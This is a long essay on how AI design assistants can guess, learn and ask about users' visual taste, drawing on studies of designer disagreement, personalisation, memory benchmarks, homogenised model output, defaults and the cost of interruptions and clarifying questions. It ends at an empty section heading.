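If every pair split the designers in the same proportion, an agreement of 0.624 would give an m of about 0.75, so the majority's choice would suit about 75% of them.

If two designers agree about 62% of the time, the majority's choice can suit at most 75% of designers on average. In practice, some pairs divide people more than others, which lowers that average. In the extreme case, the designers would all agree about a quarter of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. They would still agree with each other about 62% of the time, and the majority's choice would suit only about 62% of them on average. Peng and colleagues found that 66.9% of mild choices and 77.7% of strong ones matched the majority, or close to 70% overall.

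A default that pleased the majority would thus have gone against about 30% of individual judgments. Most of these were mild, and strong preferences for the other screen made up only about 5% of all judgments, which supports guessing when a screen is routine and easy to change. But designers used the scale very differently. One gave mild verdicts 6% of the time and another 99.5% of the time, so two designers with equally strong preferences may have chosen "better" and "much better". The versions of each screen also came from the same description and may have been more alike than the potter's two pages, so a choice between the potter's pages could produce stronger feelings.

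*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much professional designers agree about posters, logos, social media posts and other graphics. Two groups of five designers compared images from four image generators. Each group judged overall preference and several narrower criteria, with 80 requests for each of the study's nine criteria. The measure was Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two designers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Agreement ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for whether the requested text appeared correctly.

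A tau of 0.10 means that two designers agreed on 55% of pairs. The table shows these results and those for app screens as pairwise agreement, calculated with the same formula.

| What the designers judged | Pairwise agreement | Most people a majority choice can suit, on average |
|---|---|---|
| App screens: forms | 72% | 83% |
| App screens: all types | 62% | 75% |
| App screens: login, media, camera and terms | 54–57% | 64–69% |
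| Graphics: requested text appears correctly | 61% | 74% |
| Graphics: overall preference | 58% | 70% |
| Graphics: colour harmony | 55% | 66% |

Of the criteria for judging graphics, people agree most on correct text, which is partly a requirement. Colour harmony is closer to pure taste, and a default does little better on it than the 60% in the potter example.

Zhu and colleagues report that a single designer matches the majority 74% of the time, but that majority includes the designer's own vote. Designers choosing at random would score about 69% by the same measure. Comparing each designer only with the other four, using the published vote splits and counting ties as half, gives about 60%, so four designers' choices are a poor guide to a fifth designer's taste.

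Disagreement could mean that designers belong to camps, such as minimalists and maximalists, or that they share a weak preference and vary around it individually. Zhu and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by looking for cycles, in which a majority prefers image A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle for about 21% of requests, and opposed camps should produce more. The actual rates were between 6% and 15%, so the researchers concluded there were no camps. This is good evidence against a few large camps within these groups, but five people are too few to show what camps exist among designers in general.

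If the conclusion holds more widely, an assistant could start from one default for each kind of design and adjust it for the user, without first sorting users into types. But it would still have to know what most people prefer, which models predict poorly. Zhu and colleagues tested nine ready-made models, including six open vision-language models with up to 33 billion parameters. The models agreed with the majority of designers 50% to 54% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. This was partly because the vision-language models often chose the same position even after the researchers swapped the two images. A small model trained on the designers' judgments reached 61%. Larger current models may do better, but an assistant would need much stronger evidence than its own opinion to be 90% confident in a colour scheme.

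### Learning from one person's choices

Peng and colleagues also tested how much a designer's own past judgments improve predictions. They trained a separate copy of UIClip, a small model for scoring interface designs, on 360 judgments from each designer. These personal copies correctly predicted 60.2% of the designers' other choices. A single model trained on 7,200 judgments from all 20 designers predicted 57.5%, so the personal copies did slightly better with a twentieth of the data. GPT-5 predicted 57.7% without any examples and 58.9% with eight examples of the designer's own choices.

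All of these results fall short of the roughly 70% that a system could reach by always picking the design most designers chose in each pair. So the models failed to capture much of the taste designers share, as well as individual taste. Improving the models' general judgment of designs might help their predictions more than giving them more information about the user.

An individual's taste may be much more predictable in principle. The 13 designers could change their earlier choices when they wrote their explanations, but they kept 92.7% of them, even though these were the most contested pairs. They could see those choices, which probably made them look more consistent than they were. Even with a generous allowance for this, people can predict their own choices much better than current models can.

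Few users would judge 360 pairs of screens before getting a web page. Peng and colleagues reduced the number to eight in their later paper. Their method treats a new user as a mixture of earlier raters, who all start with equal weight. It shows the user a pair of screens and gives more weight to the raters whose answers fit the user's choice. To predict a choice between two new screens, it finds similar pairs in the dataset and takes a weighted vote of the raters.

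The method predicted 61.1% of choices before asking any questions and 62.05% after eight comparisons, which take two or three minutes, so nearly all of its accuracy came from other people's judgments. The comparisons may have added so little partly because the method picked each pair by expected information gain about which raters the user resembled, rather than by value of information.

A trial with 12 new users went better. Each user first wrote a description of the interfaces they liked and completed eight comparisons. For each of 20 requests, the system then generated 16 candidate screens and picked one. Users preferred its picks in about 60% of comparisons with other versions. Screens that a language model picked from the same candidates, using only the written description, won about 51%, and screens made without any information about the user won about 41%. The trial didn't include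 a version that used other people's judgments without the user's own eight comparisons. Those judgments accounted for almost all of the method's accuracy in the earlier test, so they may also account for much of its success here.

Research on images has found similar results. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) reports that a personalised model predicted which of two images a user would prefer 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, a general model of image preferences. Much higher figures usually come from simulated users. In *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a method for learning image preferences reached about 90%, but the researchers had defined each user as a fixed weighting of several automatic image scores, so the method only had to recover those weights. A real person may care about something that none of the scores measures, or about different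 things in different images.

### Learning from edits

Users also reveal their taste when they edit what an assistant has written. This takes them no extra effort, because they wanted to make the edits anyway. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) proposed PRELUDE, a framework for learning from these edits, and CIPHER, a method within that framework.

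When CIPHER receives a new writing task, it looks up the most similar earlier tasks and the preferences it inferred from each. A language model combines these into one description, such as "informal, short, no closing", and writes a draft to match. If the user then changes the draft substantially, the model compares the two versions and records a preference that would explain the edits. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description it used. Because the descriptions are stored as text rather than in a model's weights, users can read and correct them.

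Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on writing summaries and emails, with 200 documents for each task. GPT-4 played the user, with a different hidden preference for each type of document. For example, summaries of encyclopedia articles had to use bullet points, and emails about personal problems had to sound conversational. The researchers measured the user's effort by counting the words and word fragments it added, deleted or replaced. CIPHER led to less editing than the methods they compared it with, and the preferences it inferred were often close to the hidden ones.

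This test is more relevant than most because prose style is a matter of taste. But the simulated user always followed the preference for each type of document and edited every draft that broke it. A real potter might accept a draft that is slightly too formal, and CIPHER would treat the lack of edits as confirmation. An edit can also have several explanations. A potter who changes a white background to cream might like cream, dislike white or want something warmer, and each explanation would lead to a different leaflet next time.

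### Remembered tastes in the wrong setting

Many assistants now keep a memory of their users across conversations. A remembered preference improves a guess only if it still holds and applies to the task. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions with 200 composite users, created by pooling and resampling real people's social media activity. The best of the eight systems succeeded on 53.7% of the whole benchmark, which also covers feed recommendations and tasks such as replying to messages.

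Results depended heavily on the form of the memory. On questions that came after a preference had changed, GPT-5.5 scored about 80% with a written summary that it kept up to date, but 57% with a commercial memory product that retrieved individual facts. Both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also gave better personalised answers with a summary than with the full history. When personal details would have been unwelcome, the summary lowered GPT-5.5's score for restraint from 79% to 73% but raised Gemini's from 60% to 71%.

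Over-personalization means using a preference where it doesn't belong. *OP-Bench* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks for assistants with memory didn't measure it, so a system could score well by remembering everything and still serve its users badly. A potter may like dark pages with rough textures for a studio website, for example. The potter still has that preference when asking for a child's birthday invitation or a website for a friend's dental practice, but it probably doesn't suit either one.

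*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether an assistant applies a remembered preference only when it should. Each of its 1,227 items combines a preference and a request with two situations, and the preference should influence the answer in only one of them. In one item, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. The user can afford hand-poured coffee in the first situation but has only enough credit for coffee from an urn in the second.

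The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. When the models wrote their own answers, they applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the items scored, and handled both situations correctly in only 4% to 18%. They did better when choosing among four prepared replies, succeeding 24% to 66% of the time. In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 chose the correct reply in both situations, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user who could afford only the urn to skip it and visit another shop.

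Filtering memories by topic would not have helped, because such a filter classified the preference as relevant to both situations in nearly every item. Explicit instructions to consider whether a preference applied helped somewhat. With them, GPT-6 Astra applied the preference in both situations in 54% of items, down from 71%, and its success rate rose from 18% to 27%.

The items concern food, films, purchases and routines rather than visual style, where the errors might be less frequent or less serious. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option based on the preference and another that ignored it, but sending the potter one dark and one bright draft of a birthday invitation could be a sensible way to find out whether the preference applies.

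Some tastes may carry over between tasks better than others. Peng and colleagues repeatedly split the screens into two halves and checked whether each designer's written explanations raised the same concerns in both. Designers were very consistent in whether they emphasised readability or visual polish (a correlation of 0.92) and in whether they liked simple or complete screens (0.84). They were less consistent about imagery (0.68) and light or dark colours (0.53), though these two figures are less certain because few designers mentioned imagery or colour often enough to compare. If the pattern holds, an assistant could reasonably remember that the potter likes simple pages but should be more careful about carrying a dark background from one project to the next.

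### Which uncertainty calls for which question

An assistant might estimate a 60% chance that a potter wants a pale page because 60% of other users want one, or because the potter chose pale for six of ten earlier pages, with no obvious pattern. One question could settle the matter in the first case, but in the second the potter may truthfully answer "it depends".

An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that assistants should keep track of such differences. They distinguish uncertainty due to missing information, which a question can reduce, from variation in the person's own choices, which may remain however much the assistant learns. Their examples come from home assistants that act without being asked, for instance by closing the blinds. The paper doesn't test this proposal, but the distinction is useful for deciding what to ask.

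If the assistant knows only what other people like, it should ask about the user's general preference. It might ask, "Do you usually want the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches your desk?" or ask the potter whether they generally like pale or dark designs. If the assistant knows the general preference but not whether it applies, it should ask about the situation. For the blinds, An and colleagues suggest asking whether the user is working on a screen. The potter's assistant could ask who the invitation is for. Like the question about a logo, this requires no opinion about design.

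When several people will live with the result, they may disagree even if the assistant sees only uncertainty. If the potter shared the studio with a partner who had always chosen dark designs, asking the potter again about pale pages would not resolve the difference. An and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask anyone whose preference it doesn't know and, if the preferences conflict, point this out or propose a compromise that is easy to undo.

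Sometimes a user has no stable preference. They may be happy with either option, or their choice may depend on a mood or circumstance the assistant can't observe. In these cases, An and colleagues recommend that the assistant stop looking for a single preferred option. It could choose whichever option is easiest to reverse, alternate between acceptable ones, or ask only when the consequences are serious.

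Asking is pointless when a person would be happy with either option, but it can still be useful when their preference changes over time. If the potter has a strong preference today that may be different next month, it is worth asking before the leaflets go to print, but the assistant should not save the answer as a lasting taste.

An assistant needs repeated observations to tell whether a person has no settled taste or just hasn't revealed it. A home assistant can watch someone adjust the blinds every afternoon, but a potter may order one web page in several years, which usually isn't enough to tell. Some people also form a preference only while answering. The assistant can at least say where its guess came from. An and colleagues propose explanations such as "This suggestion is currently based mostly on patterns from other users", together with simple corrections such as "only when I am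 alone". If the assistant tells the potter it chose a dark background because of the studio's site, the potter can easily reply that dark colours are only for the studio.

How someone answers may also help predict their taste. Peng and colleagues noticed that people made some comparisons in seconds and took much longer over others, and that some changed their choice when they saw the same or a similar pair again. They suggest that quick choices probably reflect firm preferences and slow ones ambivalence, though their method gives every answer equal weight. If the potter answers "pale, I suppose," an assistant could build the pale page without recording that the potter likes pale designs.

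## What a wrong guess costs, and what defaults do

When an assistant guesses wrong about taste, the loss depends on how the user responds. The potter may spend time getting the page corrected, keep it despite noticing it isn't right, or never realise a better page was possible. After several wrong guesses, the potter may also stop trusting the assistant's judgment.

The most detailed observations come from Boussioux and colleagues, who studied 73 promotional websites that graduate students built for real businesses. Nine students recorded their screens and thought aloud as they worked, mostly with a tool called Lovable. A language model classified what happened in the recordings, and the researchers had not finished checking its classifications, so the counts below are approximate.

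### Corrections, compromises and things nobody notices

Every correction means another wait. The students spent a quarter of the eight recorded hours waiting for the tool, and for most of that time they just watched it work. These waits include first versions and new features as well as corrections. Stronger models can take longer. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent models, and the typical time to produce one design ranged from under a minute with Gemini 3.8 Flash to nearly 14 minutes with GPT-6 Astra and 19 with Grok 4.7. Most of the models ran at their highest reasoning setting and all of them started from scratch, so changing a background colour should be much quicker, though replacing the whole style may not be.

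Users also put up with problems they have noticed. The nine students pointed out 92 things that were broken or wrong. In 23 cases they first asked the tool for a fix, in 21 they first edited the site themselves, and in 18 they did nothing. For 34 of the 92 problems, the student never said anything positive about the result afterwards. Some of these students may have fixed the problem without commenting, but others probably left it in. Students also settled for what was there 39 times, with remarks such as "that is fine", and did so more often late in a session. An assistant therefore can't assume that a user who has stopped asking for changes likes the result.

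The 34 problems are 37% of the total, close to the 30% of mismatched potters who kept the wrong page in the worked example. However, many of the students' problems were technical faults. Users may let even more mismatches of taste pass, because they are harder to describe than a broken button.

Some mismatches go unnoticed. The students made 440 spoken judgments about the tool's work, and only 15 concerned originality, although the assignment rewarded original design. The 73 sites covered 31 kinds of business but amounted to about 12 distinct designs by the researchers' main measure. Half the sites used the same typeface, Inter. In a survey of 58 of the students, satisfaction with the AI averaged 6.4 out of 7 and had no detectable relationship with how unusual a student's site was.

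A potter who likes both pages equally loses nothing by keeping the first, but one who would have preferred the dark page is worse off without knowing it. The studio may also lose something if customers can't tell its site from a competitor's. The study can't separate these cases because it didn't show the students alternative versions of their sites. It also had no comparison group of small-business sites made in other ways, and those may look just as similar.

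Sometimes the user has a definite preference and forgets to mention it. For eight of the students' prompts, the researchers could compare what the student had said aloud with what they then typed. In this tiny sample, the students voiced 38 wishes and typed 27 of them. One wish they left out was to avoid AI-generated images. An assistant could easily have recovered such a wish by asking, because the student had already put it into words.

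Loss of trust is harder to measure. The students' high satisfaction suggests that a few faults didn't put them off, but the survey came after a single assignment, so it can't show whether someone who gets the wrong style on five projects in a row starts writing longer instructions, checking everything or using another tool.

### How a first draft narrows what follows

A correction starts from the page the assistant delivered, so a wrong guess can shape the final result even if the user asks for changes. In all of their opening prompts, the students asked the tool to build something. Only 11% of their later prompts were requests to build something, while 56% were requests for adjustments, such as making the site more "professional" or "inviting". A potter who receives the pale page will probably ask for a warmer cream before asking for dark brown.

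"Design fixation" is people's tendency to stay close to an example they have seen, often without realising it. In experiments published in 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith gave some designers a problem with an example solution and others only the problem. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but those who had seen the example produced designs that resembled it more.

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI images would help people break away from an example. Sixty people with some experience of visual design had 20 minutes to sketch characters for a friendly chatbot. Everyone saw the same example character, which had 14 distinctive features. A third worked without help, a third could search Google Images, and a third could use the image generator Midjourney. Two raters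 then counted how many of the example's features appeared in each sketch.

Based on the researchers' statistical model, a typical sketch repeated about 24% of the example's features when people worked without help, 33% when they could search for images and 35% when they could generate them. AI images increased fixation, but hardly more than an ordinary image search did. The sketches in the AI group were also slightly less original and probably less varied. Some participants seem to have carried their fixation into their prompts, and others switched from copying the example to copying Midjourney's images.

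These participants had to invent new characters, while a user who receives a draft only has to judge it. Staying close to an example can also be useful if the example is good. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises research on design contests, some of which let contestants see the leading entries. The designs in those contests were better on average but less original. A potter who wants a decent page by this afternoon might happily accept that trade-off.

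The timing of the first AI output matters too. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for arguments supporting a health claim. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write three ideas of their own first. The similarity in wording between people's ideas and the AI's, where 1 means complete overlap, was 0.90 in the first group and 0.65 in the second. Part of this gap is automatic, because the second group couldn't have taken their first three ideas from the AI. The range of each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups.

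The result concerns arguments about health, not taste, but it suggests one advantage of asking before showing anything. Once the potter has seen the pale page, the assistant can no longer find out what they would have asked for without it. This matters most if the potter already has a look in mind, since a potter without one may need the draft to form a preference.

### Why models have a house style

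Assistants often give different users similar first drafts, so fixation can push those users in similar directions. Rusia and colleagues wrote 80 pairs of design briefs. Each pair asked for the same kind of screen, such as a dashboard, but for two different businesses and with different content. The researchers used an automatic measure to score how much two designs differed, from 0 to 1. A model's two designs for a pair differed by 0.58 on average, while human designers' two designs differed by 0.90. Even a model's designs for two unrelated screens differed by only 0.81.

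Every model met more than 90% of the requirements in the briefs, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 99.2%, compared with 98.0% for the human designers. GPT-6 Astra's designs differed the most from those of other companies' models, but varied the least among themselves, at 0.47. The model seems to apply a distinctive house style to nearly everything.

The gap between models and people may be smaller than these figures suggest. The designers worked from public collections of existing designs, which would have added variety. The researchers also work for a company that makes design tools. Their measure agreed fairly well, but not perfectly, with people's judgments of whether two designs were distinct. Variety also differs from good taste, since the same dashboard layout may suit two businesses equally well.

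Written answers show a similar pattern. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8 (the maximum is 1). Different models also produced similar answers, and two wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

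Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same request have a lot in common. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains, but nobody can say how much of it is peculiar to models without a sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river, though time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

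The narrow range may come from training data. In "Improving frontend design through Skills" (2025), Anthropic argues that safe design choices, which work almost anywhere and offend nobody, dominate the web pages that models learn from. Without further direction, a model tends to reproduce them.

Human ratings may narrow the range further. Companies start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and then train it to produce answers that people rate highly. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters favour familiar text, so this training favours typical answers even when unusual ones are just as good. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness score to the answer that was more probable under a base model.

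*Verbalized Sampling* expresses the rating of an answer y, leaving out random variation, as:

r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

Here u(y) is how good the answer really is, p(y) is its probability under the base model, and α (alpha) is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model. Training then maximises the rating minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β (beta) is the strength of that penalty, the trained model gives equally good answers probabilities proportional to:

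p(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Because γ (gamma) is greater than 1, training makes common answers more common. Suppose the base model would produce a pale page 60% of the time and a dark one 40% of the time, and both are equally good. If γ were 5, the trained model would produce the pale page about 88% of the time and the dark one about 12%, even if nobody disliked dark pages.

The raters in this research judged text, so the estimates of α may not apply to web pages. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that another kind of training, on example answers, can leave a model's output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. But collecting more ratings won't remove a bias that most raters share.

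Instructions can make a model's output more varied. Anthropic's *Frontend Design*, an add-on for Claude, has the model choose a definite aesthetic direction before writing code and avoid generic system fonts and purple gradients. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) describes a method that lists the ways a set of pages differ, keeps any features the user asked for and picks the others at random. This made the pages more varied with every model tested. For text, *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for several answers with their probabilities, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for many answers worked about as well.

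More variety is useful for showing a potter that another kind of page exists, but it doesn't make a single guess more accurate. If the most popular style suits about 70% of people, as it did for the app screens that designers compared, a style picked at random will suit fewer. Anthropic's add-on also favours asymmetric layouts and unexpected typeface combinations, which a potter who asked for "clean" may not want.

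### Who bears the cost

A default suits some users better than others. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. The participants wrote in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and wrote an email asking their boss for leave. Just over half saw short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The researchers didn't tell the model where anyone lived. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

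Indian writers with the suggestions finished 35% faster than those without, and American writers 30% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. But Indian writers accepted more of the suggestions (25% compared with 19%) and gained less speed from each one. The researchers also report that Indian writers altered suggestions in more of their tasks (63.5% compared with 59.4%). This result is weak, because their test treated 100 resamples of the same data as independent, and a gap this small could easily arise by chance.

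The evidence that the suggestions changed people's style is better. A simple program that guessed each writer's country from an essay was right 91% of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 84% when they wrote with them. For the email to the boss, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%, although the email didn't call for any mention of food or festivals. The two groups' writing became more alike, but Indian writing moved further toward American writing than the other way round. Essays about Diwali written with suggestions tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, and had less about worship.

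The experiment didn't measure whether the writers minded sounding more American, and some may have been glad to in an email to their boss. But anyone who did mind would have had to notice their style changing as they typed. In a preliminary check, GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once the text had an Indian context, so writers whose habits differed from the default had to supply that context first. Similarly, a potter who likes dark pages may have to explain this for every project, while one who likes pale pages gets them without effort. An assistant's average satisfaction score can be high even if it keeps guessing wrong for the same people.

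### The case for defaults

In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people often have good reasons to leave a decision to someone else. Choosing takes time and attention, and they may not know or care much about the options. A potter who wants to get back to the kiln, for example, may see a question about typefaces as a chore. Insisting that people choose overrides their decision to let someone else handle it. A default saves them the effort, and they can still change it.

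Typical designs also have advantages. Boussioux and colleagues cite research by Jan Landwehr and others which found that people prefer typical designs at first sight and come to prefer unusual ones only after seeing them repeatedly. Many visitors will see the potter's page only once. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (Chen and Jiao, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people picked their favourite from sets of eight posters that ranged from sparse to busy. They picked one of the two middle posters 56% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. An assistant that defaults to a typical design may give many people what they would have picked themselves.

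Sunstein prefers asking people to choose when their preferences vary widely or when whoever sets the default knows little about them. Both are often true of taste, given how much even designers disagree. But a wrong colour on a web page does little harm and is easy to change, so there is less need to ask. Sunstein also suggests asking people whether they want to choose at all. An assistant could ask, "Do you have a look in mind, or shall I pick one?"

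### When a default looks like a finished answer

Research on defaults gives reason to doubt this argument's assumption that people will change a default they dislike. In an online experiment on organ donation, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) found that 42% of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Changing the default took one click, but many people who would have agreed if asked didn't opt in. So if the potter keeps the pale page, that is only weak evidence that the potter prefers it.

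Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found larger effects when people saw the default as a recommendation. A polished page from an assistant that seems to know about design could easily come across as one.

The potter is also worse off than the people in the organ donation experiment, who could see both options. A finished web page doesn't show which of its features the assistant chose arbitrarily or what it could have done instead. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the drive to make website building effortless worsens this problem. It recommends "productive friction", meaning steps that slow users down enough to question what the tool has produced.

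Stating an assumption adds very little friction. In the worked example, one sentence offering a darker page was assumed to raise the share of potters with a mismatched page who ask for a correction from 70% to 90%.

The real increase may be smaller. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) had people fill in a hypothetical end-of-life care form with one option already selected. The researchers told them about the default and, in some cases, let them revise their choices afterwards. The default still influenced what people chose. Medical forms are very different from web design, but the experiment suggests that disclosing a default may not be enough. Naming a specific alternative and offering to make it should help more, because the potter then doesn't have to imagine or describe the other page.

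How the assistant words an assumption probably matters too. "I chose a pale background because it suits ceramics" sounds like professional advice and could make the potter less willing to object. "I had nothing to go on for the colour" is more honest if the assistant was guessing, and makes it easier to disagree. But an assistant can only state the assumptions it recognises. If it uses the same typeface on nearly every page, it may not see the typeface as a choice, and so won't mention it to the potter.

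## What a question costs the user

The potter has to read a clarifying question, think about it, type a reply and then wait for the page. A question that arrives while the potter is busy with something else also breaks their concentration.

Reading and typing times are easy to estimate. Adults silently read about 238 words of English a minute, according to a 2019 review by Marc Brysbaert, so a 40-word question takes about ten seconds. People type about 36 words a minute on a phone, according to a 2019 study by Kseniia Palin and colleagues. At that speed, typing a 20-word description of a style takes about 33 seconds, and typing "dark" takes less than two. Thinking time varies much more. The potter can say at once whether the studio has a logo, but may need several minutes to decide what "warm" means.

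In the worked example, a question has a loss of 0.05 and a correction has a loss of 0.3, so a question should take one sixth as much of the potter's attention. If a correction takes three minutes, a question should take about 30 seconds. The potter can easily choose between two options in that time, but reading a request to describe a style and typing an answer takes longer.

How long a question delays the page depends on whether the potter is still at the screen. If so, the delay is only the time it takes to answer. But some models take more than ten minutes to produce a design, and people who expect a long wait go and do something else. A question that appears after they leave can delay the page for hours.

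### Interrupted work

Much of the evidence on interruptions comes from experiments in the 2000s on email alerts and pop-up windows. In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) gave 50 people a series of half-minute tasks, such as adding numbers or filling in a form. On most rounds, participants also had to do a second task, either picking a headline for a news story or deciding whether to sell some shares. Half of them got it in the middle of a main task, and the other half got it between main tasks.

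People took 3% to 27% longer on a main task when extra work interrupted it, not counting the time spent on the extra work. Those who got the extra work between tasks did not slow down. The interrupted group also made about twice as many errors, 0.22 per task compared with 0.11, and their anxiety rose about twice as much over the session. They made extra errors even on uninterrupted tasks, which suggests that expecting an interruption was itself distracting. If an assistant might ask something at any moment, a potter may find it hard to concentrate on glazing.

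Bailey, Konstan and Carlis first presented the experiment in *The Effects of Interruptions on Task Performance, Annoyance, and Anxiety* (2001), as a warning about programs that stop users whenever they need input. A question asked right after the potter's request is less of a problem, because the potter has just finished a step and is looking at the screen. Adamczyk and Bailey's *If Not Now, When?* (2004) found that pauses between steps matter within a task too. Its 16 participants edited documents, summarised videos and searched the web. Interruptions at the best moments, such as just after a participant finished an edit, caused 56% less annoyance than those at the worst, such as when a participant was halfway through typing one.

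A relevant question can be just as disruptive as an irrelevant one. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people answered emails as a personnel manager while a "supervisor" contacted them every two minutes. Some questions were about personnel and others about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party. Both kinds had much the same effect. People finished the emails in about 20 minutes, compared with 23 without interruptions, and made no more errors, but they wrote slightly less. They rated their stress at more than 9 out of 20, compared with about 7 without interruptions.

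Researchers disagree about whether interruptions slow people down or make them more stressed. Marsh (2010), in *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, reported that interrupted tasks took longer but that stress did not change, whereas Mark and colleagues found that people worked faster and felt more stress. People may be able to choose between hurrying to catch up and finishing late, so the effect probably depends on the task and the deadline.

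One question about a background colour would add little to the interruptions in an office worker's day, unless it came at a bad moment. *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) found that the 24 office workers it studied had fragmented days. The popular claim that people need 23 minutes to recover from an interruption overstates the problem. The figure comes from an interview with Gloria Mark that Gallup published in 2006, and refers to how long people took to return to interrupted work that they resumed the same day. They often did other work in the meantime.

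### The Office Assistant

Microsoft's Office Assistant is a well-known example of software that offered help at the wrong time. It was introduced in Office 97 as an animated character, by default a paperclip that people nicknamed Clippy. When someone typed "Dear" at the top of a document, it appeared and offered to help with the letter. Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and removed it from Office 2007.

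The paperclip often detected correctly that the user was writing a letter. But most people who have typed "Dear" know how to continue, so the offer of help interrupted them mid-sentence for little benefit, and did so again with the next letter. An assistant that asks about colours every time the potter wants a page could become just as tiresome, even if each question is reasonable.

In 1998, Horvitz and colleagues described Lumière, a prototype that estimated what users needed and whether help was worth offering. The Office Assistant in Office 97 was based on this research, but it kept no lasting record of a user's skills and relied on fairly simple rules to decide when to show tips.

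While designing Lumière, the researchers had hidden experts watch people use a spreadsheet and type advice to them. The experts often misjudged what someone was trying to do, but people took the advice seriously and tried the features it mentioned, which made the experts think they had guessed correctly. The experts learned to write conditional advice, such as "if you are trying to do this, then…", so that people could tell when it didn't apply. A bad question about taste could mislead both sides in the same way. If the assistant asks whether the potter prefers sage or terracotta, the potter may politely pick one without wanting either.

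### Good and poor questions in search

Studies of web search have compared good questions with worse ones. In *Asking Clarifying Questions* (2023), Zou, Sun and colleagues asked 89 people recruited online to research topics such as the city of Bellevue in Washington. One group used an ordinary search page, and the other also saw a question above the results, with up to five answers to click. Two experts wrote the questions and rated them good, middling or poor, and the researchers kept only those that users in a pilot study rated the same way. For example, a good question asked which Bellevue the person meant, while a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

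The table shows average results per search session. Satisfaction is on a scale from 1 to 5, and the last column is the number of relevant results found divided by the time taken.

| Questions shown | Satisfaction | Session time | Relevant results found | Relevant results per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 67 s | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Good ones only | 3.65 | 90 s | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Middling ones only | 3.63 | 56 s | 1.6 | 1.7 |
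| Poor ones only | 3.00 | 69 s | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| One at every search, including good ones | 3.32 | 109 s | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Poor questions lowered satisfaction by about as much as good ones raised it, although people who saw only poor questions were no slower to find results than people who saw none. Asking at every search cancelled the gain in satisfaction and made people less efficient. Individual ratings varied widely, and the paper doesn't mark any of the differences in satisfaction as statistically significant. An earlier and larger experiment, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), also found that good questions helped and poor ones did harm, but in that experiment middling questions did harm too.

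Searchers could ignore a question because the results were already on the page, and they clicked on only about a quarter of the poor questions. The potter can't ignore a question if the assistant waits for an answer before starting the potter's page. A poor question would then be more of a burden than it is in search, unless the potter can reply "you choose".

Longer questions are sometimes better. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that satisfaction tended to be higher with questions that were longer, focused on a particular aspect of the search, or were more subjective or positive in tone. A few extra words explaining what "pale and airy" would look like may save the potter more thinking time than they take to read.

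People will also answer many questions if they can see progress. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looking for a product answered between 11 and 21 questions on average. Some gave up because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant, and some of their answers were wrong. Each shopper had a specific product to find, so they could tell when they had finished. A potter answering a tenth question about a web page can't tell whether the page is getting better, so an assistant trained to need fewer questions has an advantage.

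### Less checking after an answer

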